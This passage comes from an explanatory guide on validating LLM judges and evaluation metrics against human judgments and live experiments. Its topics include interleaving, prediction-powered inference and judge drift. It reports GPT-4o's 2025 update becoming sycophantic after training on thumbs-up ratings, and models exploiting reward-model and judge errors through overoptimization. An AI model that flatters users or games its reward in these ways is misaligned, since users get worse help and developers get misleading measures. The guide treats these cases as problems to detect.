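3. The programs continue in rounds, with a new coin toss for each round.
4. The user sees a normal page of results and clicks on whatever looks useful.
5. The program that contributed more of the clicked results wins that search. Equal numbers count as a tie, which the analysis ignores.

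For each of the five pairs of ranking programs described earlier, the researchers collected about 200,000 searches with clicks ("impressions"). Interleaving became 95% reliable at about 50,000 impressions. To be equally reliable, the standard measures needed about 5,000 queries with human judgments on the three major revisions and more than 10,000 on the two minor changes. One judged query was therefore as informative as about ten impressions or fewer, but a busy search engine gets impressions for free.

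Across the five pairs, the difference in nDCG correlated at 0.88 with the size of the preference in clicks, compared with 0.69 for average precision and 0.66 for precision over the top five results. Five pairs are too few to show that nDCG is better. For the small change to the engine's parameters, average precision favored the new parameters in most large samples of queries, and nDCG found practically no difference. Clicks significantly favored the old parameters, which resampling queries could not have revealed.

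Clicks also show which changes users notice. The largest revision changed nDCG on 82% of queries, but users clicked below the point where the two rankings first differed in only 40% of impressions. Nearly everyone who searched for "facebook" clicked on the first result, which was the same in both rankings, so changes further down made no difference to them. An LLM judge that reads every answer to the end may also reward a better final paragraph that few users reach.

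Interleaving doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, since mixing sentences from two answers would make no sense. The nearest equivalent is to show users two complete answers to a question they have just asked for their own purposes. Their choices are gold assessments in the sense used earlier, but they are still preferences, much like the clicks of search users, who choose a page from its title and a short extract before finding out whether it helps.

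### Why the experiments seemed to disagree

This is partly because people make up for poor tools. Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation*, had 36 people look for good sources on 12 topics and promised $40 to whoever found the most good ones and the fewest bad ones. For four of the topics, the study secretly gave two-thirds of the participants worse results. One group always saw lists starting at Google's 300th result, while the other group's lists started at varying ranks, usually the 300th.

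Neither group found significantly fewer good sources than the control group or took significantly longer. However, both groups recognized a larger share of the few good sources that appeared, and the group with consistently poor results entered more queries per minute. Smith and Kantor also cite the 2001 question-answering experiment, in which people with the worse search engine answered as many questions but entered three times as many queries.

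Smith and Kantor conclude that people were as successful with the degraded results. People did compensate for them, but the figures don't rule out a substantial loss. Compared with the control group, the two groups with degraded results found an estimated 0.6 and 0.35 fewer good sources per search, with standard errors of 0.4, when the average was only 1.7. In the group with consistently low-ranked results, a larger share of the sources that people marked as good were actually bad.

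The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the old version solves a user's problem on 60% of attempts and the new one on 70%, and users try up to three times. If the attempts are independent, 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of users eventually succeed with the old version and 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% with the new one. The ten-point difference per attempt shrinks to less than four points in eventual success. Users also save some effort, because the average number of attempts falls from 1.56 to 1.39.

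The team should therefore record users' effort along with their success, and be careful about whether it counts more effort as good or bad. Smith and Kantor's participants entered queries faster when the results were worse. A developer who treats more messages per user as a sign of popularity could choose the version that makes people ask again.

Side-by-side choices avoid much of this difficulty. Each person sees both results at once, so differences in skill and motivation affect both sides equally, and nobody has a chance to work around the poorer result. A paired significance test has the same advantage over comparing two separate averages. This partly explains why people can clearly prefer one search engine to another and still get about as much done with either. The small size of the early experiments explains much of the rest. Votes on pairs remain the most practical way for the team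 to detect a small difference, and measuring outcomes shows whether that difference matters to users.

### When the score improves and the outcome does not

A metric can correlate with success and still fail to show which version is better. Medical researchers have this problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as survival. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the beats.

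Irregular beats did correlate with death, but it was a mistake to infer that any treatment that reduced irregular beats would also reduce deaths. The drugs had other effects on the heart that the count of irregular beats did not measure.

The invented figures below show how this could happen with the team's model. Suppose the judge rates each answer good or poor, and the new version sounds more confident than the old one but is no more accurate.

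| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge rates good | 50% | 70% |
| Users who succeed after a good rating | 80% | 65% |
| Users who succeed after a poor rating | 40% | 35% |
| All users who succeed | 60% | 56% |

The new version lowered users' overall success rate to 56%, because many of the additional answers the judge rated "good" only sounded better. If the success rates after good and poor ratings had stayed the same, overall success would have risen to 68%. Checking the correlation within each version would not reveal this problem, because users of both versions succeed far more often when the judge rates the answer good.

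A metric can also miss a change that helps users. A version that responds twice as fast may help people finish more work, but a judge that reads only the text will give it the same score. Thomas and colleagues list artificial delays among the possible controlled degradations, since a valid measure of the whole experience should be sensitive to them.

So the team needs to know whether changes in the judge's score go with changes in the outcome across many different modifications to the model. Correlating scores with outcomes across users or answers can't show this, however large the sample.

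### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' reactions can also be a misleading target. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

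The ratings did contain useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records approval at the moment of reading, which flattery can produce without helping anyone. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

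OpenAI tested the update before its general release, and the automatic evaluations generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results. These suggested that people liked the update. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the A/B tests measured engagement time and thumbs ratings. OpenAI also asked expert testers to look at tone and style, without specifically mentioning sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the favorable A/B results persuaded the company to launch it anyway. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automatic evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

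The A/B tests were weak evidence because they used almost the same measure as the training. If a developer trains a model to get thumbs-up ratings and it then gets more of them, the training worked, but users may not have benefited. Optimizing for a metric can weaken its link to the real goal, even when the metric is made up of human reactions.

OpenAI has not given figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this episode how misleading thumbs ratings are in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons also showed that people don't always favor flattery. The episode does show that the usefulness of a live experiment depends on the outcome it measures. A developer could ask users a week later whether advice had worked, or check whether code runs. A specific test for flattery would still have been useful, since some harms take longer to appear than any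 experiment lasts.

### Compare the metric with past live experiments

A developer that runs live experiments can use past ones to test a new metric. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes such a system at Microsoft's search engine Bing. According to Thomas and colleagues, Bing's collection included typical experiments from different parts of the product, experiments run only to learn about users, and some with bugs known to have harmed users. The original experimenter and evaluation specialists reviewed each experiment, using evidence such as user studies and direct feedback, and decided whether the change had helped or hurt searchers. A good metric should match these judgments.

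The review is important because without it, an experiment could be labelled good on the basis of a single misleading number. If OpenAI had labelled its past experiments by thumbs ratings alone, a metric that rewarded flattery could have passed this test easily.

*Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) names two qualities that a metric needs in live experiments. Directionality means that the metric goes up when a change helps users and down when it harms them. Sensitivity means that the metric detects a real effect. The team can test its judge for both:

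1. Choose an outcome and a period before looking at any results, for example whether users finish their task without having to ask again, and whether they say a week later that the answer helped.
2. Collect past experiments that compared two versions of the model, including those in which the new version lost or made no difference.
3. Have people who don't know the judge's verdicts decide from all the evidence which version was better for users, or that there was no clear difference.
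4. Run the judge on both versions' answers to prompts from the time of the experiment.
5. Count how often the judge favors the better version. For experiments with no clear difference, count how often it reports a significant one.

Choosing an outcome includes choosing the unit of analysis. Thomas and colleagues found that A/B test results at Bing differed by 20% depending on whether they aggregated the data by interaction, by session or by person. A few people who use the product all day can dominate an average over interactions. Since the team assigns versions to people, it should normally compute one result per person.

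Suppose the team has 40 past experiments with a clear winner, and the judge picks the winner in 30 of them. Its accuracy is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 86%. The judge is better than a coin flip, but the team can't tell whether it would be wrong in one decision out of seven or two out of five.

A coin flip is also too easy a standard. Developers usually test changes that they expect to work, so the new version may win most of the experiments. Suppose it won 26 of the 40:

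| | New version was better | Old version was better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picked the new version | 22 | 6 |
| Judge picked the old version | 4 | 8 |

Always choosing the new version would have been right 26 times, or 65%. The judge got eight decisions right that this rule would have got wrong, and four wrong that it would have got right, a net gain of four that could easily be luck. It identified only eight of the 14 harmful changes, or 57% (interval 33 to 79%). If the judge is mainly meant to stop bad releases, the overall figure of 75% makes it look much better than the evidence justifies.

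The live results contain errors too. If each result identifies the better version with probability 0.9, the same calculation as for the noise ceiling implies that a judge that agrees with 75% of them is right in about 81% of cases. The team should estimate the reliability of its live results by repeating a few experiments, rather than choose a figure that makes the judge look good.

If the team used an earlier version of the judge to decide which models to test live, the archive contains few or no models that the judge scored poorly. The team can then use it to see how often models with high scores disappoint users, but not how often models with low scores would have benefited them. To find out, the team could occasionally run a live test of a model that the judge scored slightly below the current one, after checking that it is safe.

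Besides counting right and wrong picks, the team can plot the change in the judge's win rate against the change in the outcome, with one point per experiment. Medical researchers make the same comparison across many trials before they rely on a surrogate endpoint. If a five-point lead with the judge has usually meant one more user in a hundred finishing their task, the team can decide whether a new lead is large enough to justify switching. If the points show no pattern, the team can't use the size of the lead to predict the benefit to users, even if the judge often picks the better version.

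Few teams have enough experiments for a precise estimate. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either way takes roughly 70 experiments with clear results, and five points either way takes nearly 300. A team with only a dozen can still examine the ones the judge got wrong. If the judge preferred the wrong version in three experiments, and that version gave longer answers each time, the team has reason to return to the controlled tests on length.

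The archive also covers only the kinds of changes the developer has made before. Even if a judge correctly predicted the effect of 40 changes in wording and format, it may not predict the effect of giving the model a memory of past conversations, or of training it on a new kind of feedback. Before relying on the judge for a new kind of change, the team needs to run a new live experiment and look at more than one outcome.

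## Measure how many human labels the metric saves

So far the team has tested whether its judge can replace human votes. It could instead keep collecting some votes, run the judge on many more prompts, and combine the two. The team can then use the votes to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In this approach, a judge is good if its verdicts are worth many extra votes.

### Correct the metric with a few human labels

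The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For a simple average it is the same as an estimator that survey statisticians already used. The team would apply it like this:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random and have a person choose between the old and new versions' answers to each.
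2. Run the judge on those 200 prompts and on 10,000 others.
3. Calculate how often the judge picks the new version on the 10,000.
4. On the 200 labelled prompts, subtract the judge's rate from the human rate.
5. Add this difference to the result of step 3.

In symbols, the estimate is

f̄(N) + [ȳ(n) − f̄(n)],

where f̄(N) is the judge's average over the *N* prompts without a human label, and ȳ(n) and f̄(n) are the human and judge averages over the *n* labelled prompts. Suppose the judge picks the new version on 58% of the 10,000 prompts. On the 200 labelled prompts, it picks the new version 56% of the time and people do so 51% of the time. The estimate is 58 + (51 − 56) = 53%.

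The judge's bias raises or lowers f̄(N) and f̄(n) by the same amount on average, so it cancels out. But the judge's individual mistakes on the 200 labelled prompts add noise. If the judge agrees with people on 71% of those prompts, the estimate has a margin of error of 7.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for the 200 votes alone, so the team would have been better off ignoring the judge. When preferences are split about evenly, this version of the method helps only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of prompts.

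Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

ȳ(n) + λ[f̄(N) − f̄(n)].

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is

λ = r × (s/s_f) × N/(N + n),

where *r* is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts on the same prompts, and *s* and *s_f* are the standard deviations of the labels and the verdicts. In the example λ is 0.42, so the estimate is 51 + 0.42 × (58 − 56) = 51.8%. Its variance is

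(s²/n)(1 − r²N/(N + n)).

The first factor, *s*²/*n*, is the variance of the human average alone. The second is never more than 1, so with the best weight the judge cannot make the result less precise. Dividing *n* by the second factor gives the effective number of labels, which is the number of human labels needed to get the same precision without the judge.

For evenly split yes-or-no labels, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. The judge's 71% agreement is therefore a correlation of only 0.42, and the 200 labels are worth

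200 / (1 − 0.42² × 10,000/10,200) = 242.

The table shows what 200 human labels are worth with better judges and other numbers of metric scores.

| Prompts scored only by the metric | r = 0.42 (71% agreement) | r = 0.7 (85%) | r = 0.9 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 219 | 265 | 336 |
| 1,000 | 234 | 338 | 615 |
| 10,000 | 242 | 385 | 971 |
| Unlimited | 243 | 392 | 1,053 |

Even unlimited verdicts from the team's judge would be worth only 43 additional human labels. To detect a 52-to-48 preference with 80% power, the team would need about 4,900 human labels without the judge and about 4,000 with it. The judge's 58% figure has a margin of error of one point, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias.

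The correlation is an estimate. With 200 labels, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.30 to 0.53, so the effective number of labels could be from about 220 to 275.

Judging 10,200 prompts in both orders also costs about $200 to $1,000 at the earlier prices, while 42 more human votes at a dollar each would cost $42. Scoring only 1,000 extra prompts would save 34 labels, most of the benefit, for $24 to $120. With ordinary raters, the team should probably buy more votes instead. The calculation changes with experts, because the rankings of research reports described earlier cost about $25 each, and 34 of them would cost $850.

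### Choose the labelled prompts at random

The correction works only if the judge's average error is the same on the labelled prompts as on the others, apart from chance. Suppose the judge is unbiased on short prompts but overrates the new version by ten points on long ones, and half of all prompts are long. The right correction is then five points. If raters choose to label only short prompts, the team will find no bias and will overrate the new version by five points. Collecting more verdicts this way would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the five-point error.

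Drawing the labelled prompts at random prevents this. If the team wants more labels on some kinds of prompts than on others, it can set the sampling probabilities and reweight the labels, as it would for unevenly sampled votes.

The team should also use one set of votes to improve the judge and another to correct it. If it rewrites the judge's instructions to fit the 200 votes used for the correction, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those prompts than on new ones, and the correction will be too small.

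The team also cannot reuse the correction from an earlier version, because the judge may be more biased toward one version than another. Every new comparison therefore needs its own human labels.

### Why a judge rarely halves the number of labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. In their setting, every answer has a true score of 1 or 0, such as right or wrong, and the judge also gives it a 1 or a 0. The developer knows the true scores for a random sample of answers and wants an unbiased estimate of the model's average. Let *b* be that average, and *a* the share of answers on which the judge's score is correct. The theorem states that

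if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then r² ≤ 0.5.

They also proved that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box has lower variance than the tuned estimator in this setting. The effective number of labels is therefore at most *n*/(1 − 0.5), or twice the real number, however many judge verdicts the developer collects.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones, so it is right 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its correlation would be zero and it would save no human labels.

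The condition *a* ≤ *b* describes a judge that is no better at its task than the model is at answering. This is common when developers test a new model that is stronger than any existing judge. Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than answering. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

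The theorem does not cover the team's decision, because the judge's 71% agreement is well above *b*, which in a comparison of two similar versions is the new version's win rate, about 52%. But the team faces a similar limit because human votes are noisy. To cut the number of labels by more than half when preferences are evenly split, the judge would have to agree with single votes more than 85% of the time. If one labeller picks the majority preference 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, even a judge that always picks it would have a correlation of only 0.6 with single votes, and 200 labels combined with 10,000 verdicts would give the same precision as 309 labels alone.

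Dorner and colleagues also found small savings in their experiments. On MMLU, they used one language model's answers as the key for marking another's. This was equivalent to having less than twice as many labels in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts who compared chatbot answers, the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but better judges don't remove the limit, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, and both have improved.

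Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict saves somewhat more human labels. When Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's chosen answers on MMLU with the probabilities it assigned to them, the savings rose consistently. The savings factor slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The team could likewise ask its judge for the probability that the new version's answer is better.

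### Rank metrics by the labels they save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses the method to compare metrics on six datasets from the WMT translation evaluations of 2022 to 2024. Each dataset has human scores for the output of 11 to 17 translation systems on roughly 1,100 to 2,000 texts, along with scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the share of human labels a metric saves when metric scores are plentiful, averaged over all pairs of systems. For each pair, this share is the squared correlation, across texts, between the difference in the two systems' human scores and the difference in their metric scores.

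The best metric on each dataset saved only 9% to 19% of the labels. BLEU, an old formula that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, saved 0.3% to 4%. The invented judge, with a correlation of 0.42, would save about 18%.

Ranking metrics by savings gave quite different results from ranking them by how well they order whole systems:

| Dataset | Metric | Labels saved | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
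|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 (31 metrics) | MetricX XL, trained on expert error ratings | 15.5% (1st) | 0.58 (tied 8th) |
| | COMET-20 | 9.1% (10th) | 0.67 (1st) |
| Japanese–English 2023 (35 metrics) | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% (1st) | 0.91 (tied 1st) |
| | XLsim | 5.6% (19th) | 0.91 (tied 1st) |
| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 (25 metrics) | MetricX-24 | 12.4% (1st) | 0.75 (tied 8th) |
| | BLEURT-20 | 11.1% (4th) | 0.89 (tied 1st) |

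Tau depends only on average scores, in which errors on single texts can cancel out. The number of human labels saved depends on whether the metric and the human labels show the same differences on the same texts. A constant bias toward one system doesn't reduce that number, because the human labels correct it, but a developer who uses the metric alone may rank the systems in the wrong order.

A high saving is therefore no reason to trust a metric without human labels. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher could save as many labels as one that scored the better translation higher. The team should choose the judge that does best on close pairs of models if it plans to use the judge alone, or the one that saves the most labels if it will always collect some votes.

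Gao and colleagues also found that an uncorrected metric can mislead badly. They treated each full dataset as the truth, repeatedly drew small samples from it, and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human labels, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human labels alone.

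The researchers checked the predicted savings by counting how many labels each metric actually saved in reaching 80% power. Across the metrics in each dataset, the predicted and actual savings correlated at 0.86 to 0.99. But the experiments covered only translation, so the team would have to measure its judge's savings on its own prompts.

Very small samples need a different significance test. In simulations with 20 human labels and two equally good systems, the standard test gave false alarms 7 to 12% of the time instead of 5%, mainly because 20 labels are too few to estimate the variances and the correlation reliably. A randomization test kept the false alarm rate at about 5%.

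### What the correction cannot repair

Prediction-powered inference estimates what the average human label would be if people labelled everything. If the labels measure the wrong thing, the method only estimates that wrong thing more precisely. Applied to the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, it would have accurately estimated how many users would approve of the answers. If hurried raters miss factual errors that the judge catches, the method removes the effect of the judge's correct verdicts from the average, as if it were bias.

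It also corrects only averages, while many developers use individual verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers use LLM judges to provide rewards in training and filter synthetic training data, as well as to compare models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that even in evaluation, most existing systems treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts.

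Suppose the team learns from 200 votes that its judge overrates the new version by five points because it scores long answers too high. The team can subtract five points from the win rate, but it still doesn't know which verdicts were wrong. If it uses the judge to reward answers during training, subtracting a constant from every reward won't help, because long answers will still score higher than short ones. For training and filtering, the team needs a judge that is right about individual answers, and has to test for that with human labels and controlled changes to the answers.

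## Retest the metric when models and training methods change

Each test described so far measured the judge on particular models. The team computed tau from six models, and its record on live experiments came from changes it had already made. A year later, the team will compare versions that none of those tests included, and the judge may do worse on them even if nobody has altered it.

A judge model can become less reliable on new models for three common reasons. The new models may be better than any the team tested, and their remaining mistakes may be ones the judge misses. The team may have used the judge's verdicts to train or select the models, which favors answers that exploit the judge's errors. Or the judge and the new model may share training data or derive from the same earlier model, and so have the same stylistic habits and gaps in knowledge. A stronger judge may catch the missed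 mistakes, but if the team then trains on its verdicts, models can learn to exploit its errors too.

### Newer models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a math problem. The training answers came from older models that solved 17 to 26% of the problems. The researchers tested the judges on answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50%. They built judges from three base models with three training methods, and every one was less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older ones'. Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

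Nearly all the judges trained on the newer answers did worse on the older answers than on the newer ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. These judges were still about as accurate on the older answers as judges trained on those answers. A developer who updates a judge can therefore usually rescore old models with it, which is safer than comparing scores from two different judges.

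The size of these drops may not carry over to the team's judge. The study tested whether answers were correct, not which ones people preferred, and it used small judges trained for the task instead of a large general-purpose model given instructions. The judges also lost accuracy on questions not in their training data, so new kinds of prompts are another reason to retest.

### When the judge becomes part of the system

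Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that the success of LLM judges will make them unreliable. The argument concerns search engines and systems that write answers from retrieved documents, and it has four premises:

1. Researchers validate a judge on systems that already exist, most of which don't contain an LLM judge. Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, for example, tested the UMBRELA judge on 77 runs from 19 teams at TREC 2024 and concluded that it could replace human assessors for ranking systems.
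2. Developers then build such judges into their systems, because this works. Re-sorting the results of several TREC 2024 systems with UMBRELA improved their nDCG even when people made the relevance judgments.
3. The scores become circular, since they partly measure how much access a system has to the judge's verdicts. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old word-matching formula. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.
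4. A judge can distinguish systems only by qualities that its own knowledge allows it to recognize. Once the best systems all satisfy it, their scores bunch together, even if people could still tell them apart.

Dietz concludes that researchers need fresh human judgments on current systems in every round of evaluation. Developers can copy other safeguards, such as combining several judges or varying their instructions, into the system itself.

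The first two premises have good support. So does the third in the extreme case, since a system built on the evaluator's own signal did score well at TREC. But the paper doesn't measure how large the effect is when developers use a judge in ordinary ways, such as filtering training data. A system with a circular score may still be good. Its quality may have risen along with its score, in which case the score exaggerates the improvement by an unknown amount.

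Evidence for the ceiling is indirect. *AgentJudgeBench* tested judges on 3,808 tasks in which LLMs call software tools. On hard tasks, judges of all sizes leveled off at 77 to 82% accuracy when they had no correct answer to compare with. That fits Dietz's premise, although errors in the benchmark's own labels could also produce a common limit. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) describes the effect arising during training, as the scores of different videos for the same prompt draw closer together until the reward no longer separates them.

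Thomas and colleagues accept the danger of circularity but reject a ban on LLM judges. Any evaluator, including a person, can be wrong, so a ban would not ensure that the remaining evaluation was valid. It would also be hard to decide what else to ban. For example, they ask whether a doctor may help sort a medical search engine's results if other doctors assess it.

They also point out that an evaluator can still have far more time and resources than the system it evaluates. This is reassuring when the judge is too slow to run inside a product, but less so for language models, because a developer can run a slow, compute-heavy judge during training, and the finished model then answers quickly in the style the judge rewarded.

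Their last reply is that progress can continue after a metric saturates. If every system scores 100% and users are still dissatisfied, researchers can switch to a metric that is closer to what users want and separates the systems again. But researchers need evidence from users to discover that the old metric has failed, so they still need the fresh human judgments Dietz demands.

### What happens when training targets the metric

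*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment on over-optimization, which means pushing a metric so far that real quality falls. Measuring real quality thousands of times with human votes would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

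They optimized with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The gold score followed a simple curve. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gain in gold score was

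best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that makes the result worse.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Discouraging long responses during training did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

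These experiments used models that are now old, but the problem persists with newer ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization brings no reliable gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log *M* and raises its square root by 41%, so more data is a slow remedy.

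To test this, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The predicted dependence on *M* fitted the peak gold scores closely, though plain log *M* fitted almost as well. They did not train the language model itself, and they again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models on creative writing using preferences from LLM judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of story pairs, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold score.

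Accuracy was a poor predictor of training results even among versions of the same judge. One version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs trained a better model than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Training for too long also lowered the gold score. With one reasoning judge, the model's score peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by the end of training, below the 542 of a model trained with the same judge before the judge was fine-tuned.

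The gold judge is a weak stand-in for people here. The researchers trained it on votes for human-written Reddit stories, and it comes from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges and the writing models. Like the judges that did best, it gives only verdicts, and this similarity may have helped them. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the winning model's best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) began with the same line, which human readers would probably have minded. When a different, larger Qwen3 judge compared the two kinds of model, it chose the one trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, a result consistent with no difference.

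None of these studies shows how soon human preference would start to fall. They do show that high agreement on a fixed set of answers isn't enough to make a judge safe to train on, because training changes the answers the judge scores and favors those the judge overrates.

### TREC Auto-Judge

TREC set up a shared test of LLM judges that repeats the comparison with people on new systems. *TREC Auto Judge*, the proposal for it, observes that each TREC task had adopted its own judge with little evidence that it was the best choice. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, describe how the benchmark works:

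1. Teams submit AI-written reports with citations to several TREC tasks.
2. Other teams run their LLM judges on these reports, without the names of the systems and before the official assessments exist.
3. The organizers of each task produce the official assessments.
4. Auto-Judge compares each judge's ranking of the systems with the official one, using Kendall's tau and other statistics. It delays the release of the official labels so that they don't end up in a language model's training data.

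Judge developers can submit their code, so the organizers can rerun an old judge on next year's systems or on documents with misleading passages added. The pilot used about 16,000 reports from TREC 2025 and ran until the end of January 2026.

Farzi and colleagues tested simple judges built on two language models from 2024, along with a formula that combines word matching and length. The table gives tau, with the top-weighted tau_AP in brackets.

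| Judge | DRAGUN (credibility of news articles) | RAG (answers with citations) | RAGTIME (reports, coverage of key facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula without an LLM | 0.53 (0.27) | 0.26 (0.08) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| Judge using Llama 3.1 | 0.40 (0.34) | 0.49 (0.21) | 0.69 (0.47) |
| Judge using Qwen 2.5 | 0.43 (0.36) | 0.51 (0.33) | 0.67 (0.44) |

On DRAGUN, the crude formula had a higher tau than either LLM judge, so a metric that works on one task may not work on another. Every judge also did worse at the top of the ranking. A ceiling like the one Dietz describes would produce this, but the best systems may also have scores too close to order reliably. The official rankings are uncertain too, because they use only 16 to 30 topics per task.

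Auto-Judge doesn't test preferences between chatbot answers, so a good result there wouldn't validate the team's judge. But the team can copy the procedure by finalizing the judge's instructions and recording its verdicts on new models before anyone collects human votes.

### Judges that favor their relatives

In RAGTIME, the official scores came from Auto-ARGUE, an evaluation tool using Llama 3.3. Walden, Weller and colleagues (2025) had found that Auto-ARGUE's ranking of systems correlated well with human judgments on a TREC 2024 task. The judge using Llama 3.1 agreed with the official ranking more closely than the one using Qwen on RAGTIME, but not on the other two tasks. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 belonging to the same model family. The gap in tau is only 0.02 in the table and 0.07 on a combined score for coverage and citations, so chance could explain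 it. Even so, the high tau values for RAGTIME overstate the evidence of agreement with people.

The more familiar worry is self-preference, in which a judge favors answers from its own model or a related one. Dietz cites several studies of it, including one by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), which found that LLM judges can recognize their own answers and tend to favor them. But a judge can also favor unrelated models. In Han and Kim's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models.

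A related model may have a high win rate because of the judge's self-preference or because the model is better. The team can distinguish these explanations by comparing the judge's choices with human votes and with those of a second judge from another family. Suppose people choose the related model's answers on 50% of prompts, the team's judge on 57%, and the unrelated judge on 55%. The team's judge overrates the related model by seven points, and the unrelated judge overrates it by five. Only two points are specific to the team's judge, and the other five probably come from a bias both judges share, such as favoring longer answers.

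When the team compares two versions of its own model, a judge's general preference for that model's family will usually affect both versions about equally. The risk of a biased comparison is greater if the team trained only the new version on text written by the judge's model. The new version will then write more like the judge than the old one does, and may score higher for that reason alone.

### How to retest

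The team should collect new human votes comparing its current models on recent prompts, then check whether the judge agrees with those votes as often as it did before. If agreement was 71% on 500 old pairs and the team tests 500 new ones, a drop has to reach about six points to be statistically significant. Agreement can also fall because the models have become so similar that people disagree with each other more often, so two people should vote on some of the pairs. The team should check separately whether the judge now favors one version, because the agreement rate alone won't show this.

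Controlled tests add little work. Thomas and colleagues note that labels become outdated as systems change, and that deliberately damaging the current system's output partly solves this problem. The team can add factual errors to the new version's answers and repeat the earlier test within a day.

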